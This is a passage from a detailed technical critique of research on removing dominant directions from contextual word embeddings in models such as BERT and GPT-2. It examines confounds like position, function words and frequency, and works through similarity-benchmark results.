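The replication confirmed that cluster-based removal consistently raises isotropy more than global removal does. On semantic tasks, cluster-based removal did better on some and worse on others, and some of its gains were within the margin of error. "One side experiment", on the structural information in the vectors, contradicted the original finding for GPT-2. This is almost certainly the nearest-neighbour test, because the other linguistic experiment in the 2021 paper is about verb tense and meaning.

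The disagreement may have a mundane cause. The team found the original descriptions ambiguous about data splits and some settings, and could not explain some discrepancies even after both sides had matched their data and preprocessing. Still, the disagreement leaves the claim about structure without secure support in GPT-2, the only decoder of the three models.

The test is also likely to give odd results for a decoder, at least on "the". In GPT-2, a "the" that opens a sentence has the same vector in every sentence that opens with it. Suppose 30 of the 200 groups begin this way. Each opening "the" then has 179 identical copies, only five of them in its own group, so picking a copy at random would find a group member 2.8% of the time. Removal can't change this, because identical vectors fall into the same cluster and lose the same components. In BERT and RoBERTa, the vector of an opening "the"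 can depend on the whole sentence, so it can differ from group to group. The argument doesn't apply to full stops at the end of a sentence, whose vectors depend on everything before them in all three models.

### What the sentences in a group have in common

Even where the result holds, the property that makes the sentences neighbours may not be syntax. The sentences in a group also share their length, token positions and function words, and some still have related meanings. These objections and those in the next part are based on the design of the test, not on experiments with these groups.

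Contextual embeddings retain information about position even in later layers. The final full stops of a group are at the same position, or nearly so if the tokenizer splits some words into pieces. If the 200 groups were spread evenly over 20 sentence lengths, with ten groups for each, a full stop whose vector encoded only its position would have 59 equally close neighbours, five of them from its own group. It would score 8.5%, about 20 times the chance rate.

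The function words could produce an even stronger effect. Suppose a full stop's vector were the plain average of all the token vectors in its sentence, and each word had its own direction at right angles to all others. With a full stop added, "When a train ticket is purchased, a contract is established" and its "travel document" variant share seven of their 12 tokens. The cosine of their averages would be 11/16, or 0.69 ("a" and "is" have extra weight because each occurs twice). The cosine between the train ticket sentence and another of the original sentences, "coniston water is an example of a ribbon lake formed by glaciation", would be only 0.35. The full stop would therefore be closest to the members of its own group, even though an average contains no information about word order or grammar.

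Vectors trained to represent syntax can show the same pattern. *A Multi-Task Approach for Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in Sentence Representations* (2019) reports that sentences with similar syntactic vectors are mostly unrelated in meaning but have similar surface forms. For example, "you're gonna save her life" is paired with "you're gonna give a speech". The tokenizer splits "gonna" in two, so the sentences share five of their eight tokens. But shared tokens can't explain every case. The nearest syntactic neighbour of "i have much more colours at home" was "you have a beautiful view from here", and these share only "have" and the full stop.

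Function words are arguably part of syntax, since English marks much of its grammar with them. A passive sentence, for example, is recognisable by its "was" and "by". Two full stops may be close because their sentences share a construction or because they share a "by the", and either is a nuisance to someone comparing meanings. The difference matters for the claim about what the model has encoded, because a list of the function words in a sentence is much simpler than a representation of how its parts fit together.

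The sentences in a group are also sometimes related in meaning. BERT chooses the first replacements while most of the original sentence is still there, so it tends to pick words that suit the original subject. A train ticket, for example, is a kind of travel document. In another group, an original about a "lightweight javascript library" has variants about an "editorial script" and a "complete python interface", and most of that group is still about software. Some content words stay the same in some variants, such as "lake-hanford", which appears in two of the five. To the extent that full stops pick up the topic of their sentence, this similarity in meaning would also make group members neighbours.

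*Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings* (2022) gives some evidence on these alternatives by comparing punctuation marks in the last layer of BERT. Among the common marks, commas and full stops had the widest range of cosine similarities, and two of them could have very different vectors even when they played the same role in two paraphrases. The meaning of the text hardly changes between paraphrases, so neither meaning nor the mark's grammatical role can be the main influence on these vectors. The remaining candidates are the wording around the mark, the structure of the rest of the sentence, and position. Question marks had a narrower range and were the last token in all but one example, which would fit an influence of position. But paraphrases change wording, structure and position at once, so the comparison can't show which of them matters most.

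### Why removal might lower the count anyway

The drop after removal seems to link the shared property to the dominant directions, but it could also have a less interesting cause. Rajaee and Pilehvar don't give the number of clusters and components for this test. If they used the values they had tuned on the similarity benchmark and clustered each token's vectors separately, BERT's 1,200 full stops would be split into 27 clusters, with an average of about 44 in each. If groups stay together, each cluster would contain about seven groups.

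The averages of seven groups can differ along at most six directions, and the procedure deletes 12 components from each BERT cluster. If the groups are compact, so that most of the variance in a cluster lies between them, this is enough to remove every difference between the group averages. The same is true of GPT-2, which has ten clusters of 120 vectors. There, the averages of 20 groups can differ along at most 19 directions, and the procedure deletes 30 components.

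The count of same-group neighbours would then fall no matter what made the groups distinct. For example, if the full stops from 200 groups of six paraphrases, which share a meaning but differ in structure, also formed compact groups, the same removal would scatter them just as thoroughly. The effect would be weaker if the clusters were computed over all tokens together, because the deleted components would also account for differences between words.

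A fair test would delete the same directions for groups of sentences with the same structure and groups with the same meaning. If same-structure neighbours became much rarer and same-meaning neighbours did not, the deleted directions would have to be mainly structural. It would also help to delete the same number of random directions, and to measure the effect of centring the clusters without deleting any directions. Centring alone can separate group members that k-means has put into different clusters, because it moves each cluster by a different amount.

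### Controls for length, function words and topic

Each of the alternative explanations suggests a control:

| Possible explanation | Control | Result that would favour syntax |
|---|---|---|
| Position and length | Put introductory phrases of different lengths before the sentences of a group | Members of the group remain neighbours |
| Function words | Add sentences with the same function words in a different construction | These sentences stay apart from the group |
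| Related topics | Draw the replacement words at random instead of from BERT's guesses | Members of the group remain neighbours |
| Any overlap in the input | Repeat the test on a model with random weights | The trained model scores much higher |

The second control could use the pair "The letter was sent by the office" and "The letter was found by the river". They have the same length, parts of speech and function words, but "by" introduces the sender in one and a place in the other.

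Rajaee and Pilehvar report none of these controls. Ravfogel and colleagues ran a version of the last one, using ELMo with random weights, but on content words and with a learned transformation.

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) come closer in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, a study of DeepSeek-V3, a large decoder with 671 billion parameters. They had other language models write about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings. One pair, "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush", has no words in common. Some pairs do share a function word, but the procedure doesn't hold function words constant, so the design largely deals with the second explanation in the table.

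They put the originals in one set and their partners in the other. For each sentence they found the nearest neighbour within its own set, and checked how far down the list of neighbours the corresponding sentence came in the other set. With N sentences per set and average ranks r₁ and r₂ for the two directions, their score amounts to

similarity = 1 − (r₁ + r₂) / N

If the two sets are unrelated, both average ranks are about N/2 and the score is 0. If the nearest neighbours always correspond, the score is close to 1.

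When Acevedo and colleagues represented each sentence by its last six token vectors in order, the similarity was above 0.7 in every layer. When they averaged the token vectors instead, it was lower but still above 0.4 throughout. They attribute the difference to the loss of positional information. Randomly paired sentences scored 0 in every layer.

They also removed structure directly. For each sentence, they averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, then subtracted the part of the sentence's vector that lay along this average. This removed a significant share of the similarity. When they used averaged token vectors to represent sentences, subtracting the average for a different, randomly chosen sequence had a smaller effect in every layer. When they used the last six tokens, it had a smaller effect in the early and late layers, but the random sequence's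 average also had a strong effect in the middle layers, which Acevedo and colleagues don't explain. Results were qualitatively similar for the smaller Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b.

This is better evidence for structure than the 2021 test, but it doesn't rule out length as the explanation. Sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech have the same number of words. Suppose there were five equally common lengths and the vectors encoded only length. The nearest neighbour of any sentence would have the same length, and so would the corresponding sentence in the other set, which would rank about N/10 there, giving a similarity of 0.8. Random pairing wouldn't reveal this, because it mixes up lengths along with everything else. Using the average for a different sequence wouldn't reliably reveal it either, because that sequence often has a different length.

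In the same study, Acevedo and colleagues averaged each sentence's translations into six languages to get a meaning vector. Removing this vector left the similarity between sentences with the same structure largely intact, but removing the structural average affected measures of meaning more strongly. Removing structure to compare meanings may therefore remove some of the meaning too.

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) tests structure against meaning in Pythia 410M, another decoder. One task is to find a sentence's only paraphrase among 70 sentences that have the same grammatical template but different words. The other is to find the only sentence with the same template among 70 that share its meaning. The study identified separate subspaces for the two tasks. The syntactic ones captured structure with high fidelity even though sentences with the same template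 shared very few tokens, so shared function words are an unlikely explanation. But subspaces found for this purpose need not coincide with the directions of largest variance, and the test concerns whole sentences rather than single full stops.

For the full stop in particular, one needs to separate grammar from word order. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, have a method that can do this. They approximate the vector E that a model computes for a text with an explicit formula:

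E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here fᵢ is a vector for a word and rᵢ is a vector for its role. The operation ⊗ multiplies every coordinate of one vector by every coordinate of the other, which binds the word to the role. W and b then stretch, rotate and shift the sum. Without the roles, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector. A role can be a place in the sequence, such as "second word", or a grammatical function, such as "subject". One can fit the formula with each kind of role to see which gives the better approximation.

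McCoy and colleagues found that grammatical roles affect what a model does. They edited the vectors for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object, and the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. One could fit the same formula to the full-stop vectors of the structural groups, once with positions in the sequence as roles and once with grammatical functions. If positions gave the better approximation, word order and position might account for more of the same-group neighbours in the 2021 test than grammar does.

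## Tense, part of speech, frequency and position in the dominant directions

Besides sentence structure, the dominant directions could encode verb tense, part of speech, word frequency or position in the text, all of which affect contextual embeddings. Researchers have measured each of these, but seldom while holding the others constant.

### Verb tense and verb meaning

Rajaee and Pilehvar tested whether the vectors of verbs encode tense. They used SemCor, a collection of about 37,000 sentences labeled with word senses, and kept verbs with at least two senses that occur ten times or more. For each occurrence of a verb, they measured the average Euclidean distance to three sets of other occurrences of the same verb: those with the same tense and meaning, those with the same tense but another meaning, and those with another tense but the same meaning. For "She ran a marathon", the first set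 would include "He ran home", where the meaning is roughly the same, the second "She ran a company", and the third "She runs marathons".

| Model | Same tense, same meaning | Same tense, other meaning | Other tense, same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, before removal | 48.82 | 48.19 | 50.86 |
| GPT-2, after removal | 9.32 | 9.53 | 9.49 |
| BERT, before removal | 13.44 | 14.24 | 14.87 |
| BERT, after removal | 10.31 | 10.50 | 10.32 |
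| RoBERTa, before removal | 5.89 | 6.31 | 6.86 |
| RoBERTa, after removal | 4.78 | 5.00 | 4.89 |

In BERT, the same meaning in another tense lay farther away (14.87) than another meaning in the same tense (14.24). After cluster-based removal, the order reversed (10.32 against 10.50), as it did in GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The gaps were small, between 4% and 9% of the distance before removal and between 0.4% and 2.2% after it. The results have no error bars, so GPT-2's final gap of 0.04 could easily be noise.

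The first column makes it possible to separate the effects of tense and meaning. In BERT, a change of tense alone added 1.43 to the distance before removal and 0.01 after it. A change of meaning alone added 0.80 before and 0.19 after. Removal therefore erased almost all of the tense effect, but also about three quarters of the meaning effect. RoBERTa kept about half of its meaning effect (0.22 of 0.42). In GPT-2, occurrences with a different meaning were slightly closer than those with the same meaning before removal and, as expected, farther away after it.

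Word form is also a confound in this design. Most English verbs change form with tense, so "ran" and "runs" have different starting vectors, while two occurrences of a verb in the same tense usually have the same one. The extra distance may partly reflect this difference in starting vectors. Verbs such as "put" and "cut", whose past and present forms are mostly identical, would show how much of the effect is due to tense itself, but Rajaee and Pilehvar don't report them separately.

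Whether tense is a nuisance depends on the purpose. Someone who wants all reports of a company's collapse can ignore tense, but it matters to someone who needs to distinguish a collapse that has happened from one that may happen.

### Part of speech

Babazhanova, Tezekbayev and Assylbekov (2021), in *Geometric Probing of Word Vectors*, compared principal components directly with directions that carry part of speech. To find these directions, they repeated three steps:

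1. Train a linear classifier to predict a word's part of speech from its vector.
2. Delete the directions that the classifier relies on.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and stop when it does no better than always choosing the most common label.

They did the same for named entities, using whether a word belongs to the name of a person, place or organisation. They then recorded whether each principal component had its highest cosine with a part-of-speech, named-entity or random direction. They used 57 directions of each kind for a set of 200-dimensional static vectors and 133 of each kind for BERT.

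In both cases, part-of-speech directions were closest more often than named-entity directions, and both kinds were closer to the first 20 components than random directions were. The results appear only as a plot of cumulative counts, without the cosines, so the closest direction to a component may still have been at a wide angle to it.

The comparison also favours part of speech. With the static vectors, each round of training produced 40 part-of-speech directions but only 19 named-entity directions, so the 57 part-of-speech directions came from the first two rounds and the 57 named-entity directions came from all three. Directions from later rounds are probably weaker, because they can only use information that earlier rounds left. Also, every word has a part of speech but most words aren't part of a name, and a property that hardly varies across a text can't account for much of the variance.

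### Function words from layer to layer

In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) followed eight parts of speech through the layers of two newer encoders (ModernBERT and a large BigBird) and two newer decoders (Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B). They used 539 English documents of 1,000 to 1,500 words each. The function words they studied were determiners (such as "the"), pronouns, and prepositions (such as "of"). They excluded punctuation, so their results don't apply to full stops and commas.

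They estimated the intrinsic dimension around each group of tokens, which is the number of independent ways in which nearby vectors differ. Count the neighbours k within some radius of a vector, then the neighbours k′ within a smaller radius that is τ times as large. If the vectors fill d dimensions evenly, the second count is about τᵈ times the first, so

d = log(k′ / k) / log τ

If halving the radius leaves one neighbour in eight, the intrinsic dimension d is 3. Estimating it is different from counting principal components. A coiled wire has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but its points vary along three perpendicular directions.

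Vallisa and colleagues found that function words reach high-dimensional neighbourhoods in earlier layers than content words, and also collapse into low-dimensional ones sooner. They interpret this to mean that the vector of a word such as "the" must at first allow for many possible constructions, and that fewer remain possible once the model has related the word to its noun.

The individual models are less uniform than this. ModernBERT fits the pattern best, with a broad plateau for function words before the peak for content words. In Llama, prepositions peak at layer 4 and determiners and pronouns at layer 9. But all parts of speech peak at layer 15, and determiners and pronouns peak again at layer 19, which is hard to reconcile with an early collapse. In BigBird, the dimension for determiners and pronouns falls through the first half of the network, then peaks at layer 13 along with the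 other parts of speech.

To test whether these histories identify function words, they trained a classifier on them. Its only inputs were a token's local dimension and the changes in its neighbourhood at each layer. Using the combined features of all four models, it distinguished function words from content words with an accuracy of 0.878 and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.830. (The running text labels 0.878 as F1, but the results table lists it as accuracy.) The reported precision and recall imply that about 37% of the tokens were function words, so always answering "content word" would have been right about 63% of the time. The classifier's accuracy was 0.529 when choosing among seven parts of speech.

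Grammar may not be the only reason for this success. In a document of 1,200 words, "the" can easily occur 60 times and most nouns only once or twice. In the early layers, each "the" then has dozens of near-copies, while a typical noun has few or none. A frequent noun might look similar to a function word on these measures, and the study does not control for frequency.

The vectors of function words carry information about topic as well as structure. Vallisa and colleagues averaged the vectors of either the content words or the function words in each of 928 medical abstracts from 15 specialties, then trained a classifier on each kind of average to predict the specialty. Content words did far better in the early layers of both encoders, but function words almost caught up around layer 19. By then, the vectors of words such as "the" and "of" contained nearly as much usable information about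 the topic as those of content words. Structure could still account for most of the variance in function-word vectors, because a classifier can also use directions along which the vectors vary very little.

### Word frequency

Mu and Viswanath had found that the top components of static vectors correlate with word frequency. Rajaee and Pilehvar plotted contextual embeddings of the tokens in an STS dataset along two principal components and coloured each token by its frequency in Wikipedia. Words of similar frequency lay close together, and the pattern faded after cluster-based removal of the dominant directions. They concluded that these directions partly correspond to frequency, but the plots don't show how strong the relationship is.

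Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space*, extended the analysis to a version of BERT that Google trained on 104 languages. They sampled 500 Wikipedia sentences each in English, Spanish and Arabic, and again found that words of similar frequency lay near each other. But rare words lay near the origin and frequent words far from it, the reverse of English BERT, so there was no general rule about where frequent words lie.

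In the multilingual study, Rajaee and Pilehvar also tested whether the dominant directions encode the same thing in different languages. They computed clusters, means and components on English sentences and used them to process sentences in other languages. The scores below are correlations with human similarity ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Sentence pairs | Before removal | Directions from English | Directions from the same dataset |
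|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic–Arabic | 51.76 | 52.76 | 64.26 |
| Spanish–Spanish | 64.15 | 65.69 | 70.88 |
| Spanish–English | 31.26 | 43.82 | 46.23 |

They concluded that the dominant directions carry similar information across languages. The Spanish–English result fits this, but half of those sentences are English. For pairs entirely in Arabic or Spanish, removing the English directions gave only 8% and 23% of the gain from removing the language's own. The isotropy score I(W) of the Arabic embeddings stayed below 0.0001 after removing the English directions, compared with 0.60 after removing their own. Most of the removed information therefore seems to lie along different directions in each language, even if it's the same kind of information.

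### Position and outlier dimensions

The argument that position matters began with outlier dimensions, which are single coordinates with extreme values for most inputs. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (Luo, Kulmizev and Mao, 2020) found one coordinate in BERT that had the lowest value in 96.6% of token vectors. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 had the highest value in every vector, and coordinate 77 had the lowest in 88%. The same coordinates were already extreme in some of the position vectors that these models add to their input.

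Luo and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict a token's position from its vector. They measured each coordinate's contribution as its value times its weight in the classifier, ignoring the sign. The outlier coordinates contributed most, but this is weak evidence that they encode position. The classifier had no constant term, and a coordinate that is large and nearly the same for every token can act as one. Such a coordinate would contribute heavily even if it carried no information about position, and Luo and colleagues note that the outlier values vary little across vectors.

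They also trained RoBERTa from scratch with and without position vectors. Only the model with position vectors developed an outlier coordinate. However, the model without them barely worked. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely candidates for each word, was 354, against 4.3 for the other model. The outlier could therefore be missing because of poor training rather than the lack of position information.

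Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, offered token frequency as another explanation for the same two coordinates in RoBERTa and for two in BERT. The size of these coordinates correlated with a token's frequency in the training data much more strongly than the size of random coordinates did. In BERT, the correlation was highest in the middle layers for one coordinate and in the first layers for the other. Leaving out the special tokens, which are very frequent and have fixed positions, didn't change the overall trend.

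Neither explanation covers every model. Multilingual BERT uses position vectors but has no major outliers, which led Rajaee and Pilehvar to conclude that position vectors can't be responsible. This shows only that position vectors aren't enough to produce outliers, since they could still be necessary. Frequency doesn't explain the outlier dimensions that Puccetti and colleagues found in a vision model, which processes image patches and has no vocabulary. Disabling two of these dimensions reduced the model's accuracy on a 100-class task from 92.5% to 84.9%.

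The dispute also matters less for the dominant directions than it seems to, because a coordinate that is extreme but almost constant mainly shifts the mean. It can raise the cosines of unrelated words without affecting the principal components much. In English BERT, a single coordinate accounts for 38.5% of the average cosine between random tokens. In multilingual BERT, no coordinate accounts for more than 4.1%, yet the space is still strongly anisotropic.

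Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, provide more direct evidence. They split the vector of the token at position t in text c into four parts:

h = μ + posₜ + ctx_c + remainder

μ is the mean of all vectors. The positional part posₜ is the average of all vectors at position t, minus μ, and ctx_c is the average of all vectors in text c, minus μ. Averaging over thousands of texts cancels most of what is specific to each one, so posₜ captures what tokens at the same position have in common.

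They then compared the positional part's largest stretch along any direction with that of the whole centred cloud. The figures below are averages over layers.

| Model | Relative size of positional part, web text | Relative size of positional part, Wikipedia | Cosine between positional and text parts, web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| BERT | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
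| Llama 2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Squaring these ratios turns them into ratios of variance. The variance that position alone produces along its strongest direction is about 70% of the whole cloud's variance along its first principal component in GPT-2, and about 2% in Llama 2. Position was therefore a major part of the dominant directions in the kind of model that the 2021 work examined, but not in Llama 2. This is probably because GPT-2 and BERT add a position vector to every token's input, while BLOOM and Llama 2 use position only when they compute attention.

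The positional part doesn't come from grammar either. Song and Zhong found that the positional vectors in BLOOM had much the same shape when they replaced the texts with random tokens, which have no grammar. The shape is a smooth curve in roughly ten dimensions, so neighbouring positions have similar vectors. Position should therefore matter more across a text of hundreds of tokens than among full stops that all fall between the eighth and twentieth tokens.

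Subtracting position leaves meaning mixed with grammar, word frequency and everything else that varies between tokens at the same position. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) uses a similar split and calls the remaining part the "semantic vector", although it contains more than meaning.

### A theory of frequency and anisotropy

Bernas and colleagues have a theory of how frequent tokens could make an embedding space anisotropic during training. It combines a derivation from assumptions with measurements that support the derivation less than they seem to.

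The derivation assumes that the vectors around a token's ideal position μ lie on a smooth, curved surface, and that they become rarer with distance from μ. On a curved surface, the straight-line distance t between two points is shorter than the distance r along the surface:

t² ≈ r² − κr⁴/12

κ measures the curvature, and it is 1 for a circle of radius 1. A point one unit along that circle is only 0.96 units away in a straight line. A point 0.1 units along it is 0.09996 units away, so at this scale the circle is practically straight.

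If frequent tokens stay close to μ, their vectors cover an almost flat region. The part of their displacement from μ that lies along the tangent plane at μ grows in proportion to t, while the part that points away from the plane grows only with t². A linear layer's training update is proportional to its input. Bernas and colleagues derive that updates along the plane are at most proportional to t, and updates away from it at most proportional to t². They conclude that training strengthens the directions in the plane, that later layers come to depend on these directions, and that this dependence strengthens them further.

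This argument has a gap because both results are upper limits. Updates away from the plane are relatively small only if updates along it come close to their own limit, and the derivation doesn't establish that they do. Grammar doesn't appear in the equations. Bernas and colleagues introduce it through earlier research that found grammatical relations in embedding spaces, and they don't measure its effect separately from frequency's.

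They first tracked each token's input vector across training checkpoints. In decoders from the Pythia and SmolLM2 families, the vectors of frequent tokens stayed closer to their own average, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and log frequency. In two EuroBERT encoders, the correlations were −0.2 and 0.1. The decoder results support the assumption that frequent tokens stay close to μ, but only for input vectors during training. A trained model has a single input vector for "the", but Ethayarajh found that the contextual embeddings of "the" are among the most variable.

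For the second measurement, Bernas and colleagues examined the updates to the layers of ten models. In each layer, they found the directions along which activations early in training varied most, and compared the size of the updates along them with that of updates along equally many directions at right angles to them. In the last layer of the smaller EuroBERT, updates along the high-variance directions had 18.6 times as much energy per direction as the others early in training, and 1.7 times as much late in training. Other early ratios were much larger.

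This result is nearly true by construction. The update to a linear layer is a sum of terms, each the product of an error signal and an input vector. If the inputs have 100 times as much variance along one direction as along another, and the errors are unrelated to the inputs, the update will on average have 100 times as much energy along the first direction. This holds regardless of the surface's curvature or the tokens' frequency.

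A supplementary measurement compares tokens of different frequencies by how closely the updates to each token's input vector follow the main directions of that vector's own path, relative to random directions. In the Pythia model with a billion parameters, early in training, the figure is 129 for "to" and 3.3 for "generator", as the theory would suggest. In OLMo-1B, it is 16.2 for "for" and 4.9 for "but", yet 14.9 for "robust", which is about 1,300 times rarer than "for".

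### Telling the properties apart

Function words are frequent and tend to occur in particular positions. In English, "the" often opens a sentence, and the full stop nearly always ends one. A direction that separates full stops and "the" from rare nouns could therefore encode frequency, grammatical class, position or a mixture of these.

Comparing occurrences of a single token removes some of the ambiguity. Every full stop has the same frequency and part of speech, so neither property can explain why full stops from the same structural group were neighbours in the 2021 test. Position, the tense of the sentence and the frequency of the surrounding words could still explain it, because they differ from one full stop to the next.

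The same distinction applies to the covariance formula for token types. A token's frequency contributes only to the spread between the means of different types. So does its part of speech, except for words such as "that", which can be more than one part of speech. Position and sentence structure contribute mainly to the spread within types. A principal component can therefore encode frequency if it is computed from a cluster of full stops, commas and articles, but not if it is computed from full stops alone.

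Statistics can only partly separate the properties in mixed clusters. Suppose frequency alone predicts 50% of the variance along some component, word class (function or content) alone predicts 45%, and the two together predict 55%. Then 10% of the variance is linked only to frequency and 5% only to word class. The other 40% that they predict could be due to either property, and adding more ordinary text doesn't resolve which.

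Words whose frequency is unusual for their grammatical class would better show whether a component tracks frequency or class. "Amid" is a function word but much rarer than "of", and "time" is a content word but more frequent than many prepositions. "Amid" should lie near nouns that are about as rare if the component tracks frequency, and near "of" if it tracks grammatical class.

A similar check would be useful for the correlation that Puccetti and colleagues found. A few tokens, such as the comma, the full stop and "the", are far more frequent than all others, so they can largely determine a correlation with raw frequency. A coordinate that only separated punctuation and articles from everything else could then appear to track frequency. Excluding BERT's special tokens doesn't rule this out, but repeating the calculation on nouns alone would.

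## Similarity benchmarks before and after removal

Sentence similarity benchmarks are the main evidence that removing dominant directions helps in comparing meaning. Rajaee and Pilehvar reported large gains on seven of these benchmarks and attributed part of them to a weaker structural bias in punctuation and stop words. The gains are too large to be noise, but other treatments of the same vectors raise the scores about as much, some without deleting anything.

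### How an STS score is computed

An STS dataset consists of sentence pairs that people have rated from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (same meaning). To score a model, researchers average the token vectors of each sentence, compute the cosine of each pair, and check whether the pairs with the highest cosines are the ones that people rated highest. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. For n pairs without ties, it is

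ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / [n(n² − 1)]

Here dᵢ is the difference between pair i's rank by cosine and its rank by human rating. A ρ of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and a ρ of −1 means they are in reverse order. Most papers report ρ multiplied by 100.

Suppose people rate four pairs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a model's cosines are 0.99, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.96. The model reverses the order of the second and third pairs, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Cosines of 0.9, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1 would also give 0.8, because ρ depends only on the order. The very high cosines of an anisotropic space therefore don't lower an STS score by themselves. A dominant direction lowers the score only if it changes the order of the pairs.

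Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. The yearly STS datasets have several subsets, and a popular evaluation toolkit scores each one separately and averages the results. *ConSERT* (2021), a paper on training sentence embeddings, instead merges the subsets before scoring. This probably explains why plain BERT scores 49.37 on STS 2014 in *ConSERT* but 59.75 in Rajaee and Pilehvar's results. Scores on the STS benchmark (STS-B) are much closer, at 48.18 in *ConSERT*, 47.4 in Rajaee and Pilehvar's paper and 47.3 in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024).

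### The 2021 results

Rajaee and Pilehvar scored each model without removal, after global removal and after cluster-based removal. The last three columns are plain averages over STS 2012 to 2016, STS-B and SICK-R, a dataset of simple sentences rated for how related they are.

| Model | STS-B, no removal | STS-B, global | STS-B, cluster-based | All seven, no removal | All seven, global | All seven, cluster-based |
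|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-2 | 24.8 | 55.7 | 62.3 | 35.7 | 59.2 | 61.8 |
| RoBERTa | 56.0 | 70.1 | 71.4 | 52.8 | 65.4 | 67.2 |

Global removal produces most of the gain, including 97% of BERT's improvement on STS-B, 92% of RoBERTa's and 82% of GPT-2's. Clustering first raises the score further in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, but usually only slightly. An independent replication found that clustering helped on some semantic tasks and not on others. These results weaken the link between the gain and the removal of structural information, because the evidence about structure concerns directions within clusters. Global removal may delete much the same information, but Rajaee and Pilehvar ran their nearest-neighbour test only with cluster-based removal.

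The gains also vary a lot between datasets. Cluster-based removal adds 18.6 points to BERT's score on STS-B and 16.4 on STS 2013, but only 1.5 on STS 2015.

The researchers tuned both methods on the STS-B development set. Except for SICK-R, the other datasets overlap with STS-B, which consists of pairs from the yearly STS contests (Stankevičius and Lukoševičius, 2024, *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models*). On SICK-R, BERT gains 5.1 points, RoBERTa 5.7 and GPT-2 14.5, so removal helps there too. But clustering contributes only 0.1, 1.1 and 0.3 points of these gains. Tuning one or two numbers can't produce an 18-point improvement, though it could account for some of clustering's small advantage.

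### Classification and the CoLA result

Rajaee and Pilehvar also trained a small neural network on BERT's vectors for six classification tasks, without changing BERT's weights. Scores are accuracies in percent, except for CoLA, which uses the Matthews correlation (0 for guessing, 100 for a perfect result).

| Task | What the classifier decides | No removal | Global | Cluster-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
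| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 54.4 | 56.2 | 56.5 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable | 38.0 | 38.8 | 40.7 |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence is positive or negative | 80.1 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences mean the same | 70.2 | 72.1 | 72.4 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 60.0 | 60.7 | 61.0 |
| BoolQ | Whether the answer to a question is yes or no | 64.7 | 64.9 | 66.4 |

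The CoLA score rose by 2.7 points, more than any other score in the table, although it is on a different scale. One would expect it to fall, because CoLA tests grammar and the deleted directions supposedly hold structural and syntactic information.

One possible reason is that two sentences can have nearly the same pattern but differ in grammaticality, as "The cat sleeps." and "The cat sleep." do. A direction that separates short statements from long passive sentences would not help tell them apart. BERT may also represent the grammar that matters for CoLA in many directions, so that deleting 12 out of 768 in each cluster removes little of that information.

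Another possible reason has nothing to do with language. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a classifier, has trouble with inputs that vary far more along some directions than along others. In the simplest case, a linear model with squared error, each training step multiplies the remaining error along direction i by

1 − ηλᵢ

where λᵢ is the variance along that direction and η the step size. If the largest variance is 100, η has to stay below 0.02 or the error along that direction will grow. With η = 0.01, the error along a direction with variance 1 shrinks by only 1% per step and takes 69 steps to halve. Without the large direction, the step size could be 100 times bigger. Rajaee and Pilehvar indeed found that training converged faster after removal on RTE and BoolQ. If they stopped training before the original vectors had caught up, faster convergence alone would raise the scores.

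Stankevičius and Lukoševičius applied several remedies for uneven vectors, including global removal, to twelve classification tasks with BERT and found only negligible improvements. Training a classifier sets a separate weight for each direction, so a large direction can end up with little influence. Cosine similarity has no trained weights, which would explain why the same remedies help far more on STS. The CoLA result therefore makes it unlikely that the deleted directions hold much of the grammar needed to judge whether a sentence is acceptable, but it doesn't show that they hold no structural information.

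### The shared mean

Rajaee and Pilehvar don't report STS scores for centring alone, so it is unknown how much of the gain from global removal comes from subtracting the mean and how much from deleting components.

Centring alone can change the ranking of pairs. Write two sentence vectors as m + a and m + b, where m is the shared mean and a and b are much shorter and at right angles to it. Then, approximately,

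cos(m + a, m + b) ≈ 1 − ‖a − b‖² / (2‖m‖²)

When the mean is large, cosine ranks pairs of vectors by the distance between them. After centring, it ranks them by the angle between the centred vectors. For example, the vectors (10, 3, 0) and (10, 1, 0) have a cosine of 0.982, while (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.990, so the second pair ranks higher. Subtracting a mean of (10, 0, 0) changes the cosines to 1 and 0, which reverses the order.

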